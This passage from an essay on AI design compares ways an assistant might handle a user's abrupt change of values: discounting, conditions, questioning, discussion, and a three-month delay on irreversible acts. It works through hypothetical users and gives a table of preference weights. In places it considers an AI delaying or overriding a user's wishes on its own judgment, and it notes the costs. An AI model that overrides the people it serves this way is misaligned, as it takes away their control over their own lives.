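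Under such a rule, the AI could fill Leo's evenings with campaigning this week, but it would wait three months before selling the guitar his grandfather left him or giving up the flat he shares with friends. A professor of ethics who asked for the same things would wait just as long. The rule would also apply to people who wanted to prevent change, such as a teenager who asked the AI to keep her values fixed for life.

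The delay gives people time to notice several kinds of mistake, though it does not by itself make anyone's view better grounded. Leo might learn that he was wrong about the factory, discover what a month without music is like, or spend a few weeks away from the people who were urging him on. Waiting helps less when someone's circumstances stay the same. Jayamma had accepted unequal pay for years, and another three months would probably have made no difference.

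Researchers do not seem to have tested such a rule on changes in people's values, and it could sometimes do harm. While he feels determined, the man who wants to be free of heroin might ask the AI to block his dealer permanently. If he had to wait three months, he might never go through with it. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people plan to hold out for a later reward but choose the immediate one when the moment comes. Marta would have a similar problem if she asked the AI never to give weight to her contempt again, because her short-lived wish would pass before the delay ended. The AI could still stop giving weight to her contempt today if it remained free to restore that weight later.

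Designers could make exceptions for people like these, but they would then have to judge whose wishes were well enough grounded to deserve one. They would also have to decide what counts as irreversible. Leo could lose his friends after a year of missed evenings, even though he could have made up for any one of them. And if the AI delayed something the campaign urgently needed, the fish might die in the meantime.

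### What would happen to Leo

The effects of these approaches on Leo can be compared with a discount of 0.5. His conviction that he should care only about the river has a weight of 0.9 and opposes all his other preferences equally. The comparison needs some assumptions about how he would respond:

- **Conditions.** Leo says he would drop his view if the factory were not the main source of the pollution. The AI thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is, and averages the two results.
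- **Short questions.** His conviction has a weight of 0.9 on half of the occasions when the AI asks and 0.5 on the others. The AI again averages the results.
- **Discussion.** After a weekend with a hydrologist, a factory worker and the woman who has worked on the river for twenty years, Leo decides that the river should come first but not be everything. His endorsement changes from −1 to −0.5.
- **Delay.** His view stays the same, but the AI waits three months before doing anything irreversible.

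| Approach | Music | Old friends | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| No discount | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discount of 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Conditions | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Short questions | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Discussion | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The discussion and the discount give the same weights, but after the discussion Leo has changed his view himself, so he has less reason to resent the result. But the discussion might not move him, and then he would lose all three preferences.

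Checking Leo's condition protects the most while the AI is unsure, and it is the only approach in the table that leaves him any comfort. That protection lasts only until the AI finds out where the pollution comes from. Leo then either gets all his old preferences back or loses them all. If he said that no fact could change his mind, the AI would have nothing to check.

Short questions about Leo's conviction protect him only if his answers vary. When they do, the AI does better to work out the result for each of the two weights and average the results. If it averaged the weights first and used 0.7, he would keep 0.1 for his friends and nothing for music. If Leo is equally sure every day, the AI might learn more by asking whether he would miss his oldest friend's wedding for a march. If he said that of course he would go to the wedding, that would show he does not really want to care only about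 the river.

The moral graph is not in the table because it ranks values and does not produce weights for one person. An AI using the graph could offer Leo a value from the woman with twenty years' experience, such as caring for the river in a way he could keep up for decades. He might recognise it as a wiser version of his own. If he didn't, and the AI used it anyway because most people preferred it, the AI would override him more completely than a discount of 0.5 would, which at least keeps his view in the calculation.

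In the short run, a delay protects less than the discount does, because it leaves the AI working entirely for the river. But the discount wouldn't stop the AI from giving up his warm flat on the first day, because his comfort would have no weight. With the delay, he would still have the flat and the guitar three months later.

By then Leo may be as certain as he was at the start. The AI would have to either let him give up the flat or make him wait longer because it still thought he knew too little. If it kept making him wait, it would be discounting his view after all, and would be giving it no weight in the decision about the flat.
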